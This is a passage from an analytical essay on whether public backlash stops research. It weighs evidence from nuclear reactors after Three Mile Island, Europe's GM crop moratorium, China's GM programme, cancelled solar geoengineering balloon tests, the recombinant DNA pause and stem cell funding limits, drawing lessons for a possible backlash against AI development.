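
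The method works only if the other countries show what the United States would have done without the accident. The comparison excludes countries that also cut back, such as Belgium and Sweden, because including them would contaminate it. It relies instead on countries that kept building, notably France, Japan and the Soviet Union. But American utilities had been cancelling orders for years before the accident, and they might not have built like the French state utility in any case. The artificial country also matches the real one only loosely before 1979, with 49 reactors in 1970 compared with the real country's 78. The accident surely accounts for some of the missing reactors, but 188 is probably too many.

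They apply the same method to patents, comparing one category of nuclear patents with a weighted combination of the others, and find a shortfall of about 340 US patents worth some $3 billion. The category covers obtaining energy from radioactive sources and using their radiation. Reactors and nuclear power stations have separate categories, and neither shows a similar break in 1979. This agrees with Berthélemy's finding that reactor patents peaked in 1984.

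Patents in the chosen category also fell suspiciously fast, from about 250 a year worldwide before the accident to around 30 in 1980. Much of the research behind patents issued in 1980 must have taken place before the accident, so a cut in research could hardly have reduced the number that quickly. One other possible explanation is that patent offices changed how they classified inventions.

Their largest estimates also include growth in reactor size. Using 65 yearly observations, they find that each additional patent in this category is associated with reactors about 7 megawatts larger. They infer that new reactors would have reached about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, compared with about 1,250 for those actually under construction that year. The US nuclear fleet would then have had roughly five times its present capacity, with larger reactors accounting for about 70% of that total.

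No company has built a reactor anywhere near 4,000 megawatts, so the calculation extends a straight line far beyond the data. In the same regression, patents on reactors themselves have no detectable relationship with reactor size. The two series may simply have risen together until the 1970s. Poberejsky and Gex accept that their study does not establish how patents affect capacity.

### The research that carried on

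US government spending on nuclear research peaked at nearly $6 billion in 1979, in 2022 prices, and fell to about $0.5 billion by the late 1990s. Funding for breeder reactors fell from $2.5 billion in 1979 to $0.1 billion in 1986. But American universities kept awarding about 85 doctorates a year in nuclear physics and 104 in nuclear engineering throughout the last quarter of the twentieth century.

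Cheap research held up much better than expensive research. Breeder reactors, which were still at the pilot stage, also had problems of their own, including the fear that their plutonium would end up in weapons, so Three Mile Island cannot explain the whole cut. Still, the pattern weakens the argument that frontier training runs would survive a backlash because laboratories did, since training runs resemble pilot projects in cost.

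The US Navy kept developing new reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It paid for the reactors and used them itself, and it did not need to sell electricity or persuade people to accept a new power station near their homes.

Fusion research continued with less money. Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atoms, whereas existing reactors split heavy ones. US spending on fusion research fell from $1.6 billion in 1979 to $0.4 billion in 1996, in 2022 prices. When the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended raising the budget from $232 million in fiscal 1997 to $240 million the next year, it blamed "budget pressures" for the earlier restraint. No accident had discredited fusion, and it had no commercial market to lose. The cuts therefore suggest that governments would have reduced spending on research into ordinary reactors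 even without a backlash, though perhaps less deeply.

Programmes in other countries kept much ordinary reactor research going. France and South Korea started with American designs and then developed their own. South Korea developed its APR1400 from a design by the US firm Combustion Engineering. The United States, France, Japan and Germany produced about 90% of the patents in Berthélemy's study, and he notes that these four countries were also the most active in building and exporting reactors.

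Russia and China account for many of the reactors outside his twelve countries, with 25 and 22 construction starts between 1974 and 2008. Csereklyei reports that Russia did not build a new plant until 2006, about twenty years after Chernobyl. China first planned about 40 gigawatts of new capacity by 2020, then raised the figure to between 70 and 80, seven to eight times its 2010 capacity. It chose a few standard designs, which makes it easier to apply experience from one project to the next.

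This record partly supports Jeffrey Heninger's claim that countries now building nuclear power stations still use designs from before 1970. Two types of water-cooled reactor, both developed in the early decades of nuclear power, make up about 90% of world capacity. Reactor size grew by about 10% a year until the late 1970s and then levelled off at around 1,000 megawatts, even in countries that kept building.

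The details of reactor designs did change, however. Csereklyei describes emergency cooling that works without electricity, a structure in the European EPR that catches molten fuel, and an American design, the AP1000, with far fewer pipes and valves. Foreign programmes kept improving a familiar type of reactor but rarely brought a new type to market. One exception is China's HTR-PM, a gas-cooled reactor that entered commercial operation in December 2023 and draws on German research from decades earlier.

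Japan's research did not survive intact after Fukushima. By 2015 its spending on nuclear research had fallen to half the 2010 level.

### Was US reactor research zero in 1998?

The common claim that US federal funding for reactor research reached zero in fiscal 1998, the budget year that began in October 1997, is nearly true if reactor research means developing new reactor technology. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) identifies 1998 as the low point, with essentially no such funding apart from about $12 million, in 2012 dollars, for research and training reactors at universities. Congress approved $7 million (not adjusted for inflation) for university reactors that year, $3 million more than the year before.

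The claim is wrong on a broader definition. Nuclear Engineering International's *US DOE seeks increase in commercial R&D programme* reports that the Department of Energy requested $361 million for nuclear research in fiscal 1999, an increase of $56.2 million, which implies about $305 million for fiscal 1998. Some of the difference may be spending on work other than reactor development, since the National Academies mention continued spending on closing an experimental breeder reactor and maintaining the national laboratory in Idaho.

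Funding soon began to recover from its low point. The 1999 request included $24 million for a new programme, the Nuclear Energy Research Initiative, and the Department of Energy held a workshop in April 1998 to plan it. By fiscal 2021, after two decades of recovery, federal spending on nuclear research and development had passed $1.3 billion in 2012 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is still well under half of what the government spent on fission research in 1979, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. It is even further below what the budget would have been if it had kept growing.

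Construction has recovered even less in the United States. Only two reactors permitted since the accident have been completed, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Makarin and colleagues report that their estimated cost had already risen from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, whereas recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Labour is cheaper in China, but Chinese builders also had recent practice.

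World nuclear capacity never stopped growing for long. It continued to rise after Chernobyl, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). By the mid-2020s, China had about half of all the reactors under construction.

### Cheap fuel, slow demand and rising costs

Backlash was only one reason for the halt in reactor building, and in the United States it may not have been the main one. Koomey and Hultman attribute much of the halt to slower growth in demand. US electricity consumption grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered power stations expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until 1984.

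US interest rates also peaked at about 20% between 1979 and 1981, which hurt projects that needed years of spending before they earned anything. Costs were already rising before the accident, partly because utilities started building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other problems together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. Csereklyei found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation on construction, but few countries had complete data.

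Fossil fuels were cheaper than nuclear power for much of this period. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported that utilities favoured gas and coal for new power stations, and that the Clinton administration had cut nuclear research because it preferred to fund energy efficiency and alternative sources. Two decades later, Physics Today listed cheap gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons forecasters expected US nuclear capacity to shrink further.

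These causes are difficult to separate from backlash, because opposition can raise costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear power stations cost more to build in US states with stronger pro-environmental politics, while coal-fired ones did not. This is only a correlation, but it fits a history in which protests, lawsuits and changing safety rules delayed construction.

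Fossil fuel companies may also have strengthened the backlash. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who had received more money from the fossil fuel industry were more likely to vote against nuclear power. Before the accident, donations were not associated with anti-nuclear votes.

The fall in research after the mid-1980s is also hard to attribute to a single cause. Public reactor research peaked in 1985 and patents in 1984. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but oil prices had also collapsed after Saudi Arabia raised production in 1985, which made alternatives to oil less attractive. The International Energy Agency's *Declining energy research budgets are a cause for concern* (2017) shows public money in its member countries moving from nuclear research to fossil fuels, mostly coal, in the 1980s and 1990s, and later to efficiency and renewable energy.

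These rival causes reduce the share of the damage attributable to the accidents, but they do less to support the idea that research continues when deployment stops. Reactor designers lost the same future sales whether utilities stopped ordering because of protesters, interest rates or cheap gas, and within a few years they were applying for far fewer patents.

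## GM crop research after Europe stopped approvals

Cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand make it hard to tell how much backlash alone affected reactor research. GM crops are an easier case, because farmers outside Europe kept buying them. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports that GM crops covered 58.7 million hectares worldwide in 2002, and *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that they covered 191.7 million by 2018. If European research shrank while the area planted worldwide more than tripled, the most likely cause is in Europe.

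### A moratorium without an accident

The European Union (EU) approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998, then approved no more for many years. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001. The ministers imposed this moratorium without a law, by no longer approving applications.

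Menrad (2004), in *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*, links the halt to "mad cow disease" and other food crises of the 1990s, which had damaged public trust in the authorities responsible for food. No deadly accident with a GM crop preceded the halt. Between 1996 and 1999, support for GM crops fell in every EU country except Spain and Austria, according to a European Commission press release carried in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003). Governments were already divided, with at least one member state raising concerns about every application to market a GM crop during the 1990s.

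The moratorium ended in 2004, after the EU adopted new rules, including one that requires a label on any food made from a GM crop, even if no trace of the modification is detectable. But the market for GM seed hardly reopened. Of the 202 approvals the EU granted by 2018, 199 allowed the use of GM crops in food or animal feed, which mostly meant imports. Only three, all for maize, allowed planting. Europe's GM fields never covered 150,000 hectares, less than 0.1% of the world total.

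Europe's suspension of GM crop approvals, which lasted about five years, turned into a closure of more than twenty. The closure applied to commercial use, and companies could still ask national authorities for permission to run field trials.

### Why reports give three figures for the fall in field trials

A GM crop takes 8 to 12 years of research and development to reach the market. Field trials, the pilot stage, show whether the inserted gene is stable, how the crop compares with existing varieties, and whether it poses risks to health or the environment. Regulators need these results to approve a crop, so trials lose much of their purpose when approvals stop.

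The number of GM crop trials in Europe fell sharply after 1998. Press reports put the fall at 76%, about 80% or 87%. All three figures come from a 2003 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and two German partners. The study counted notifications, the applications that developers must submit before a trial. Lheureux and Menrad, who both worked on the study, give the fall as 76% between 1998 and 2001.

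The 87% comes from a *Nature Biotechnology* news story, which the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch reproduced as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003). The story extends the comparison by a year, using an estimate for 2002. "About 80 per cent" comes from a press release by the Fraunhofer Institute, one of the German partners, in CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*. The release gives no end year, so the figure is probably a loose rounding of the 76%.

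The estimate of 33 notifications for 2002 was too low. A later review, the European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008), found 56 that year and put the peak at 264, in 1997.

| Fall | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 254 notifications in 1998 | 61 in 2001 |
| 87% | 254 in 1998 | 33 in 2002 (early estimate) |
| 79% | 264 in 1997 | 56 in 2002 (later count) |

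The loosest of the three figures is thus close to the final count, but it covers only field trials. *Putting GM trials back on the table* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reported that the number of GM research projects had dropped by around 80%. That is a much larger claim, and the JRC study did not find such a drop.

Notifications rose again after 2002 and reached 111 in 2007, but 31 of those came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004. About 80 came from the fifteen older members, less than a third of their 1997 peak. The mix of trials also narrowed. Large companies submitted around 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, while the share from research institutes fell from about half to 15%. More than half of the trials under the new rules tested maize.

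The Commission's review suggests that smaller organisations dropped out partly because of the cost of running trials, the paperwork, and doubts about future sales. Vandals had also destroyed many trials, and a small company finds it harder to absorb such a loss.

This partial recovery did not last. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* reports another fall of 90% during the 2010s. By March 2026, developers were submitting only "very few" applications for trials of conventional GM crops, according to *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), a count by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering. More than twenty years after the moratorium ended, there had been nothing close to a catch-up.

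### Cancelled projects and surviving laboratories

The JRC study also covered research that had not reached the field. Between February and April 2002, its researchers sent questionnaires to companies, universities and public institutes and interviewed some of them. They asked whether each organisation had cancelled any GM project in the previous four years.

| Type of organisation | Respondents | Cancelled at least one project |
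|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| Universities | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

The often-repeated "two-thirds of large firms" therefore means about 19 companies. The figure also doesn't measure how much research they gave up, since a company that dropped one project out of fifty counts the same as one that closed its laboratory. A large company runs more projects than a university department, so it has more chances to cancel one. The researchers also didn't ask American organisations the same question, which would have shown how many cancellations are normal in this field.

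The reasons respondents gave most often were unclear or demanding regulation and an uncertain market, each named by between 16% and 21% of them. Respondents also cited cost and technical feasibility. Universities and public institutes more often blamed a lack of funding or doubts about whether the science would work. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on innovation in genomics at Edinburgh University, told *Nature Biotechnology* that companies were showing "rational behavior" by waiting for the new rules. She also thought the Commission had been reluctant to propose GM research for its own funding programme because the European Parliament had to approve it.

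Plenty of laboratory research continued. The Fraunhofer press release described the European pipeline as "chock-full" of GM plants. Laboratories were also working on a wider range of crops than were in field trials. Input traits, such as resistance to insects or weedkillers, help the farmer, while output traits, such as a different starch or oil, change the product. Input traits made up 38% of European laboratory projects and output traits 39%. In field trials from 1991 to 2001, the shares were 77% and 18%.

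The gap between laboratory research and field trials is clearest for plants that produce medicines. They accounted for 11% of the laboratory projects but only 16 European field trials in eleven years. Over nearly the same period, US regulators issued 198 permits for such plants, and most of the trials took place from 1999 onwards. Some of the gap is normal, since output traits were at an earlier stage of development everywhere. But American developers were moving these plants into field trials at a time when few European developers were.

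There are also signs of damage to basic research. Menrad cites Reiss and Dominguez Lacasa, who analysed scientific papers from seven fields of biotechnology across the EU in 1995–96 and 1999–2000. Plant biotechnology was the only field with significant negative growth. Menrad concludes that legal uncertainty over sales had affected the science. The moratorium itself is unlikely to have been responsible, because papers from 1999 and 2000 mostly describe work that began before June 1999. The measure also concerns specialisation, so it may partly reflect faster growth in medical fields.

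### American trials and the companies that left

The United States had no comparable collapse. Its regulators approved 1,141 field trials in 2002, their highest total and twenty times the number of European notifications that year. This ratio overstates the difference, because American developers had to file again every year, while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. The 61 European notifications of 2001 amount to about 160 trial-years, still far below the American level of around 1,000. American trials then fell to 867 in 2007, 24% below their peak, so a fall in trials is not always a sign of backlash.

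European companies did some of the American work. Germany's Bayer, Monsanto and DuPont together ran 48% of US trials, and Bayer had more GM soybean varieties approved there than any other company. In a 2003 press release, the Commission said that large firms had moved research, field trials and sales outside the EU, while small ones had stopped taking part in innovative plant biotechnology. It named no companies and gave no numbers.

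The best-known departure came in January 2012, when the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, in Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing crops intended only for European farmers. But it kept research sites in Berlin and Ghent. BASF had waited more than thirteen years after the October 1998 approval, and the end of the moratorium had not reopened the market.

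Europe's share of world investment in agricultural research and development fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than 10% by 2013, according to *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*, which attributes the fall to European regulation. This suggests a large shift of money, but the figure covers much more than GM crops, and the share could have fallen because spending rose elsewhere.

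European opposition also affected some American projects. Monsanto had planned to introduce a weedkiller-resistant wheat between 2003 and 2005, but countries that import wheat objected, and American growers feared losing their main export markets. In 2004 the company stopped its plans to sell the wheat, although the US government had not banned it. Evidently, foreign customers can keep a crop off the market without a ban at home, at least when farmers export it.

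### Did Europe's halt slow innovation elsewhere?

In *Nature Biotechnology* in August 2009, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett argued that Europe's halt slowed GM research around the world on product-quality innovations, such as better nutrition, slower ripening or easier processing. These correspond roughly to the output traits in the JRC study. The UC Davis press release *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes two surveys. The first traced the history of 558 such innovations, and the second covered 49 more that developers expected to finish by 2015.

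Many of the early breakthroughs, such as those in flower colour and fruit ripening, date from the 1980s. The number of innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined, although the researchers had expected it to grow through the 1990s as the first products came to market. Zilberman said the drop seemed "most closely linked" to the end of European approvals in 1998 and its effect on regulators elsewhere.

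The evidence for that link is mainly the timing, which is suggestive but not decisive. The levelling off began in about the same year as the last European approval and before ministers agreed on the moratorium. Interest in these traits was already weakening in the United States, where Menrad reports that traits for food and industrial uses fell from around 30% of field trials in 1995 to 17% in 2001. Lheureux and Menrad mention a commercial explanation: such crops are expensive to produce and have to be kept separate from others all the way to the buyer. High production costs had also kept some conventionally bred crops with special qualities from spreading.

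The survival of input traits, which benefit farmers, can support either side. Europe's halt covered both insect-resistant maize and slow-ripening fruit, yet input traits moved through development fairly quickly, so the halt cannot be the whole explanation. But a farmer in Iowa whose harvest goes to animal feed will buy insect-resistant seed whatever European shoppers think, while a tomato with a better flavour has to appeal to shoppers. Backlash would then hurt consumer products most, as Graff and his colleagues suggest.

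The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, paid for part of the study. Its members stood to gain from evidence that regulation was holding back useful products, which is a reason to examine the causal claim more closely than the count of innovations. The finding that growth stopped in the late 1990s fits the European trial data, but how much of the decline Europe caused remains unknown.

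### China paid for research without planting food crops

China's government funded GM crop research generously while letting farmers grow few GM crops. In 2008 it began a research programme with a budget of about $3.8 billion up to 2020. For most of that time, cotton and papaya were the only GM crops Chinese farmers could plant commercially.

GM rice shows how far research could go without leading to a product. In China, a GM crop must pass through laboratory work and three stages of field testing to receive a biosafety certificate, which is only the first step towards commercial planting. The agriculture ministry certified two insect-resistant rice lines in 2009 but had not cleared either for sale when the certificates expired in August 2014. It renewed them that December, but the rice still did not reach the market. *Agricultural biotechnology in China* counts 457 certificates for modified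 plants, animals, microbes and their products between 1997 and the end of 2024.

Public opposition contributed to the delay. Asia Society's *China's Genetically Modified Dilemma* cites a 2018 national survey in which 46.7% of respondents had negative views of GM organisms and 14% regarded them as bioterrorism against China. In 2013 an army general claimed in a newspaper that the West was using GM crops to threaten China's food supply. Heilongjiang, the main soybean-growing province, banned GM planting in 2016, against national policy. Meanwhile, China imported huge quantities of GM soybeans for animal feed and cooking oil.

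Chinese research survived this because it did not depend on selling seed. The government funded most of the work and did most of it through state companies and institutes. The more than 7,600 private firms accounted for only 10% to 20% of research and development. The government's motive was food security, which became more urgent as relations with the United States worsened.

The programme survived, but Asia Society describes China's overall capabilities in seed research as relatively weak, because of low investment and poor protection of intellectual property. One state company held most of the country's 1,225 seed patents. China also acquired expertise from abroad when the state-owned ChemChina bought Syngenta, a leading Swiss developer of GM crops, in 2017. The price was $43 billion, more than ten times the budget of the research programme.

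China's market opened in December 2023, when the agriculture ministry approved 37 GM maize and 14 GM soybean varieties after three years of trials. The ministry had planned about 270,000 hectares of GM maize for 2023, and farmers planted roughly 670,000 in 2024. Malaya (2025) reported industry forecasts of 2.7 to 3.3 million hectares for 2025, or up to 7% of China's maize fields. Qin and Merel (2026), in *From Trials to Commercialization*, described the country as moving from cautious pilots to nationwide planting.

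Approvals cannot remove the limit that land places on China's soybean production. Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* calculates that China would need more than 100 million acres (about 40 million hectares), around a third of its arable land, to replace its soybean imports at present yields.

The Chinese case shows that a government can keep piloting a technology for fifteen years while the public rejects the product. China also had finished varieties to plant once its policy changed. European companies that had stopped their trials would have needed years to reach that point.

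### Europe reopens the market for gene editing

Europe's own change of policy concerns a newer technology, gene editing, which the EU calls "new genomic techniques" (NGTs). Conventional genetic modification usually inserts a gene from another organism, whereas gene editing makes targeted changes to a plant's existing DNA. It is most often done with CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. EU law treated gene-edited plants as GM crops, and in April 2021 the European Commission concluded that this would hold back innovation.

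On June 17, 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which divides gene-edited plants into two categories, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) explain in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. NGT-1 plants have only a few changes of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. Once the authorities have confirmed this, the law treats them much like ordinary crops. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale. There is still no comparable route for edited farm animals or microbes.

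The rules apply two years after they enter into force, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, so breeders cannot use the easier route before mid-2028. Parliament also insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can never qualify as NGT-1, so the market is as closed as before to the products that the original backlash stopped. Weedkiller tolerance alone accounted for 42% of the traits in European field trials up to 2001.

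Testbiotech counts about 100 field trials of edited plants in Europe since 2016, mostly of maize and potatoes. The EU received more notifications for GM trials in 1997 alone. The count includes Britain, which has stopped requiring formal approval for such trials since leaving the EU. If the new law draws companies back, trials should increase before 2028, because breeders will want crops ready to sell.

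### What decided whether research survived

Research in Europe did best where it was cheap and did not depend on sales. About three-quarters of universities and public institutes reported no cancelled GM projects, and laboratories kept studying traits that nobody was testing outdoors. Expensive work continued in the United States because the seed market was growing, and in China because the state was concerned about its food supply. European field trials and products for European farmers had neither source of support, and most ended.

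Reactor research followed the same pattern. Patents fell after orders dwindled, and cheap university work held up better than costly prototypes. The crop case also shows that halting approvals can greatly reduce pilot-stage research. European governments never banned field trials, but notifications of them fell by nearly four-fifths in five years.

The lesson for AI depends on whether field trials declined because they were visible to protesters or because they no longer led to a sale. If vandalism had been the main problem, AI labs would have much less to fear than seed companies did, because a frontier training run has no outdoor plots to destroy. But the organisations in the JRC survey mostly blamed regulation and the market, and a training run is exposed to both if it is meant for a product the lab can no longer sell.

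Seed companies could also close a European project and sell much the same maize in America, so research suffered less worldwide than in Europe. AI companies could similarly sell elsewhere if a backlash were confined to one country, but not if a disaster frightened customers everywhere.

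## Cases where backlash stopped the research itself

Research on reactors and GM crops shrank largely because their markets shrank. In solar geoengineering, recombinant DNA and human embryonic stem cells, opposition affected the research directly, when there was still little or nothing to sell.

### Solar geoengineering: a taboo and two cancelled balloons

Solar geoengineering, which no country has tried, would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

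Opposition to geoengineering began with the writing of papers, the cheapest stage of research. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, and only one or two papers appeared each year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an article that made the subject respectable. AI Impacts says the number of papers then grew more than 20-fold in two years.

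The source it cites, *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014), gives somewhat lower numbers. The paper counts 16 publications on solar methods from 1990 to 2007 and 15 in 2008 alone, about 17 times the earlier yearly average. The count reached 49 in 2013. For climate engineering as a whole, including methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air, publications rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008. A twentyfold rise is roughly right for solar methods, but it started from about one publication a year, so a few active research groups could have produced it.

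Crutzen's part in the rise is also hard to isolate. The journal *Climatic Change* had published a set of papers in 1996 on whether humanity could or should engineer the climate, so the taboo was never complete. Campaigners and governments were paying more attention to the subject by 2008, and some researchers may have attached a fashionable label to existing work. Still, something was probably holding the field back, since it produced only one paper a year for so long on an idea this cheap.

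After 2006 the opposition concentrated on outdoor experiments. SPICE, a British project, planned to pump about 150 litres of water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, to test equipment that might later spray particles. Its main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, had given it £1.6 million. The test was due in autumn 2011, but the council postponed it to allow more public consultation. More than 50 campaign groups signed a letter against it. The team cancelled the test in May 2012.

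Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, gave several reasons for cancelling the experiment, which Cressey reported in *Canceled*, a *Nature* article. There were no agreed rules for such experiments. Two people connected with the project had also applied for a patent on related technology, and most of the team learned of this a year into the work. Watson found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment" but still thought it premature. In his full statement, which Stephen (2012) quoted on a geoengineering mailing list, he added that all the partners had agreed to cancel, and that another delay would have had the same effect as cancelling because the results were losing their value to the project.

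The funder had more direct power than that statement suggests. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, said the council had still not given its approval. "It's their money," he said, so the team could not spend it on something the council had told them not to do. Laboratory work and computer simulations continued.

SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment, was to release a small amount of particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved. Before that, the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory in charge, wanted to test the balloon's equipment over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The group stressed that this flight would carry no particles, and that operators around the world had flown more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019.

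The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for conducting the project in Sweden or anywhere else. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, then called off the flight in agreement with Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2021). Harvard's advisory committee for the experiment had recommended suspending flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there.

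SCoPEx never made a flight. The researchers told its advisory committee in late 2023 that they intended to suspend the project, according to a closing statement forwarded to a mailing list (Lockley, 2024, *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*). Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended, ten years after the researchers conceived it. David Keith, one of its two founders, blamed critical news coverage and pressure from activists in an interview with Frumkin and Peng (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*). Keith had moved to the University of Chicago the year before, which probably also hurt the project. Harvard continued its other research on solar geoengineering.

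*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 points for SPICE. These are Harrison's own judgements after a few hours of reading on each case, and Harrison has taken part in protests against AI. Still, protest does seem to have mattered more for SCoPEx, since SPICE also had a patent dispute and a hesitant funder.

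The few tests by others were too small to replace these experiments. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, released less than 10 grams of sulphur per balloon over Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government banned such experiments in January 2023. An independent researcher in Britain flew two balloons in 2021 and 2022 with equipment costing under $1,000 and did not measure their effect on the atmosphere. A Russian field test in 2009 also gave little information useful for later tests.

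AI Impacts thinks that blocking research has blocked deployment. Large countries will not use a technology with unknown risks, and outdoor tests are the way to measure those risks, but opponents resist the tests partly because nobody has shown the technology to be safe. In the reactor case, by contrast, lost sales led to less research. AI Impacts also gives a reason to doubt that governments were ever very tempted to use the technology, estimating the net gain to one large country at around $10 billion a year, a small fraction of the benefit to the world.

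### Geoengineering tests and bans in 2025 and 2026

Funding for solar geoengineering has returned faster than experiments have. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) found that known spending rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025, and thinks the real amounts are at least three to four times higher. Most of the known money came from philanthropists and governments. In 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million in funding, some of it for small outdoor experiments.

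Solar geoengineering now has private investors too. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, Hiar (2026) reports that backers of start-ups such as Stardust, which raised $60 million in 2025, are betting that governments will eventually pay for cooling. Some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for research. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage, which would give the field the powerful supporters it used to lack.

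Most of the work that SPICE and SCoPEx were meant to begin has still not been done. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a research plan for sulphur-based cooling, allows four to eight years and $70 million to $150 million for small outdoor experiments. It estimates that they would remove about 25% of the uncertainty about how well the method cools. A later phase, which would test how particles spread around the world, could cost more than $1 billion.

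In the United States, some of the opposition has shifted from environmentalists to people who believe that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Florida's airports began reporting suspect aircraft that October, according to a headline in *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2025). *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a campaign called the GeoFight that uses lawsuits, donations and social media to oppose sunlight-reflecting technologies.

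These laws can stop an outdoor test that has money and willing scientists, but only within one state. Some of them may not last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argued in August against state and federal bans on research. By November, its *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) described Alaskans turning away from a ban and towards a permit system.

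### Recombinant DNA: scientists stop themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, as they do to make GM crops. In 1973 researchers in California showed that bacteria could copy such DNA. The backlash began among the biologists best placed to use the method, some of whom worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease, although no accident had occurred.

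In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The signatories, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, had no legal power to enforce the request, but researchers worldwide appear to have complied.

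The pause lasted about seven months for most of this work. In February 1975 around 140 scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists kept the ban on a few of the most dangerous experiments.

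The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to follow them to keep their grants, and most companies said they would follow them voluntarily.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, then went further than the scientists had. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest safety level, and some of its own biologists objected. In July 1976 the city council, led by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, imposed a three-month moratorium on work at the two highest levels, which it later extended. A review board of local residents heard evidence from both sides and recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. In February 1977, about seven months after the moratorium began, the council wrote those safeguards into city law. Less risky work had continued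 in Cambridge throughout, and the council's decision applied only within the city.

The rules delayed some American research after the pauses ended. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, in England, because the NIH required the strictest containment for that experiment. The experiment failed because the team's material contained rat DNA. Genentech, a startup, avoided the requirement by building the gene chemically, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines soon afterwards, as experience suggested that early fears had been exaggerated.

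The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that a profession can stop research quickly and across borders without a law. But the scientists had asked for only a short delay in a few experiments, and they expected to go back to work. Few would have signed a letter asking colleagues to abandon the field, and a longer pause would have had to continue after companies like Genentech entered it.

### Embryonic stem cells: withholding federal money

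Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for research and possibly for treating disease. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroyed the embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could fund research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells grown from one original sample. Private donors, companies and state governments could still fund work on new lines. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

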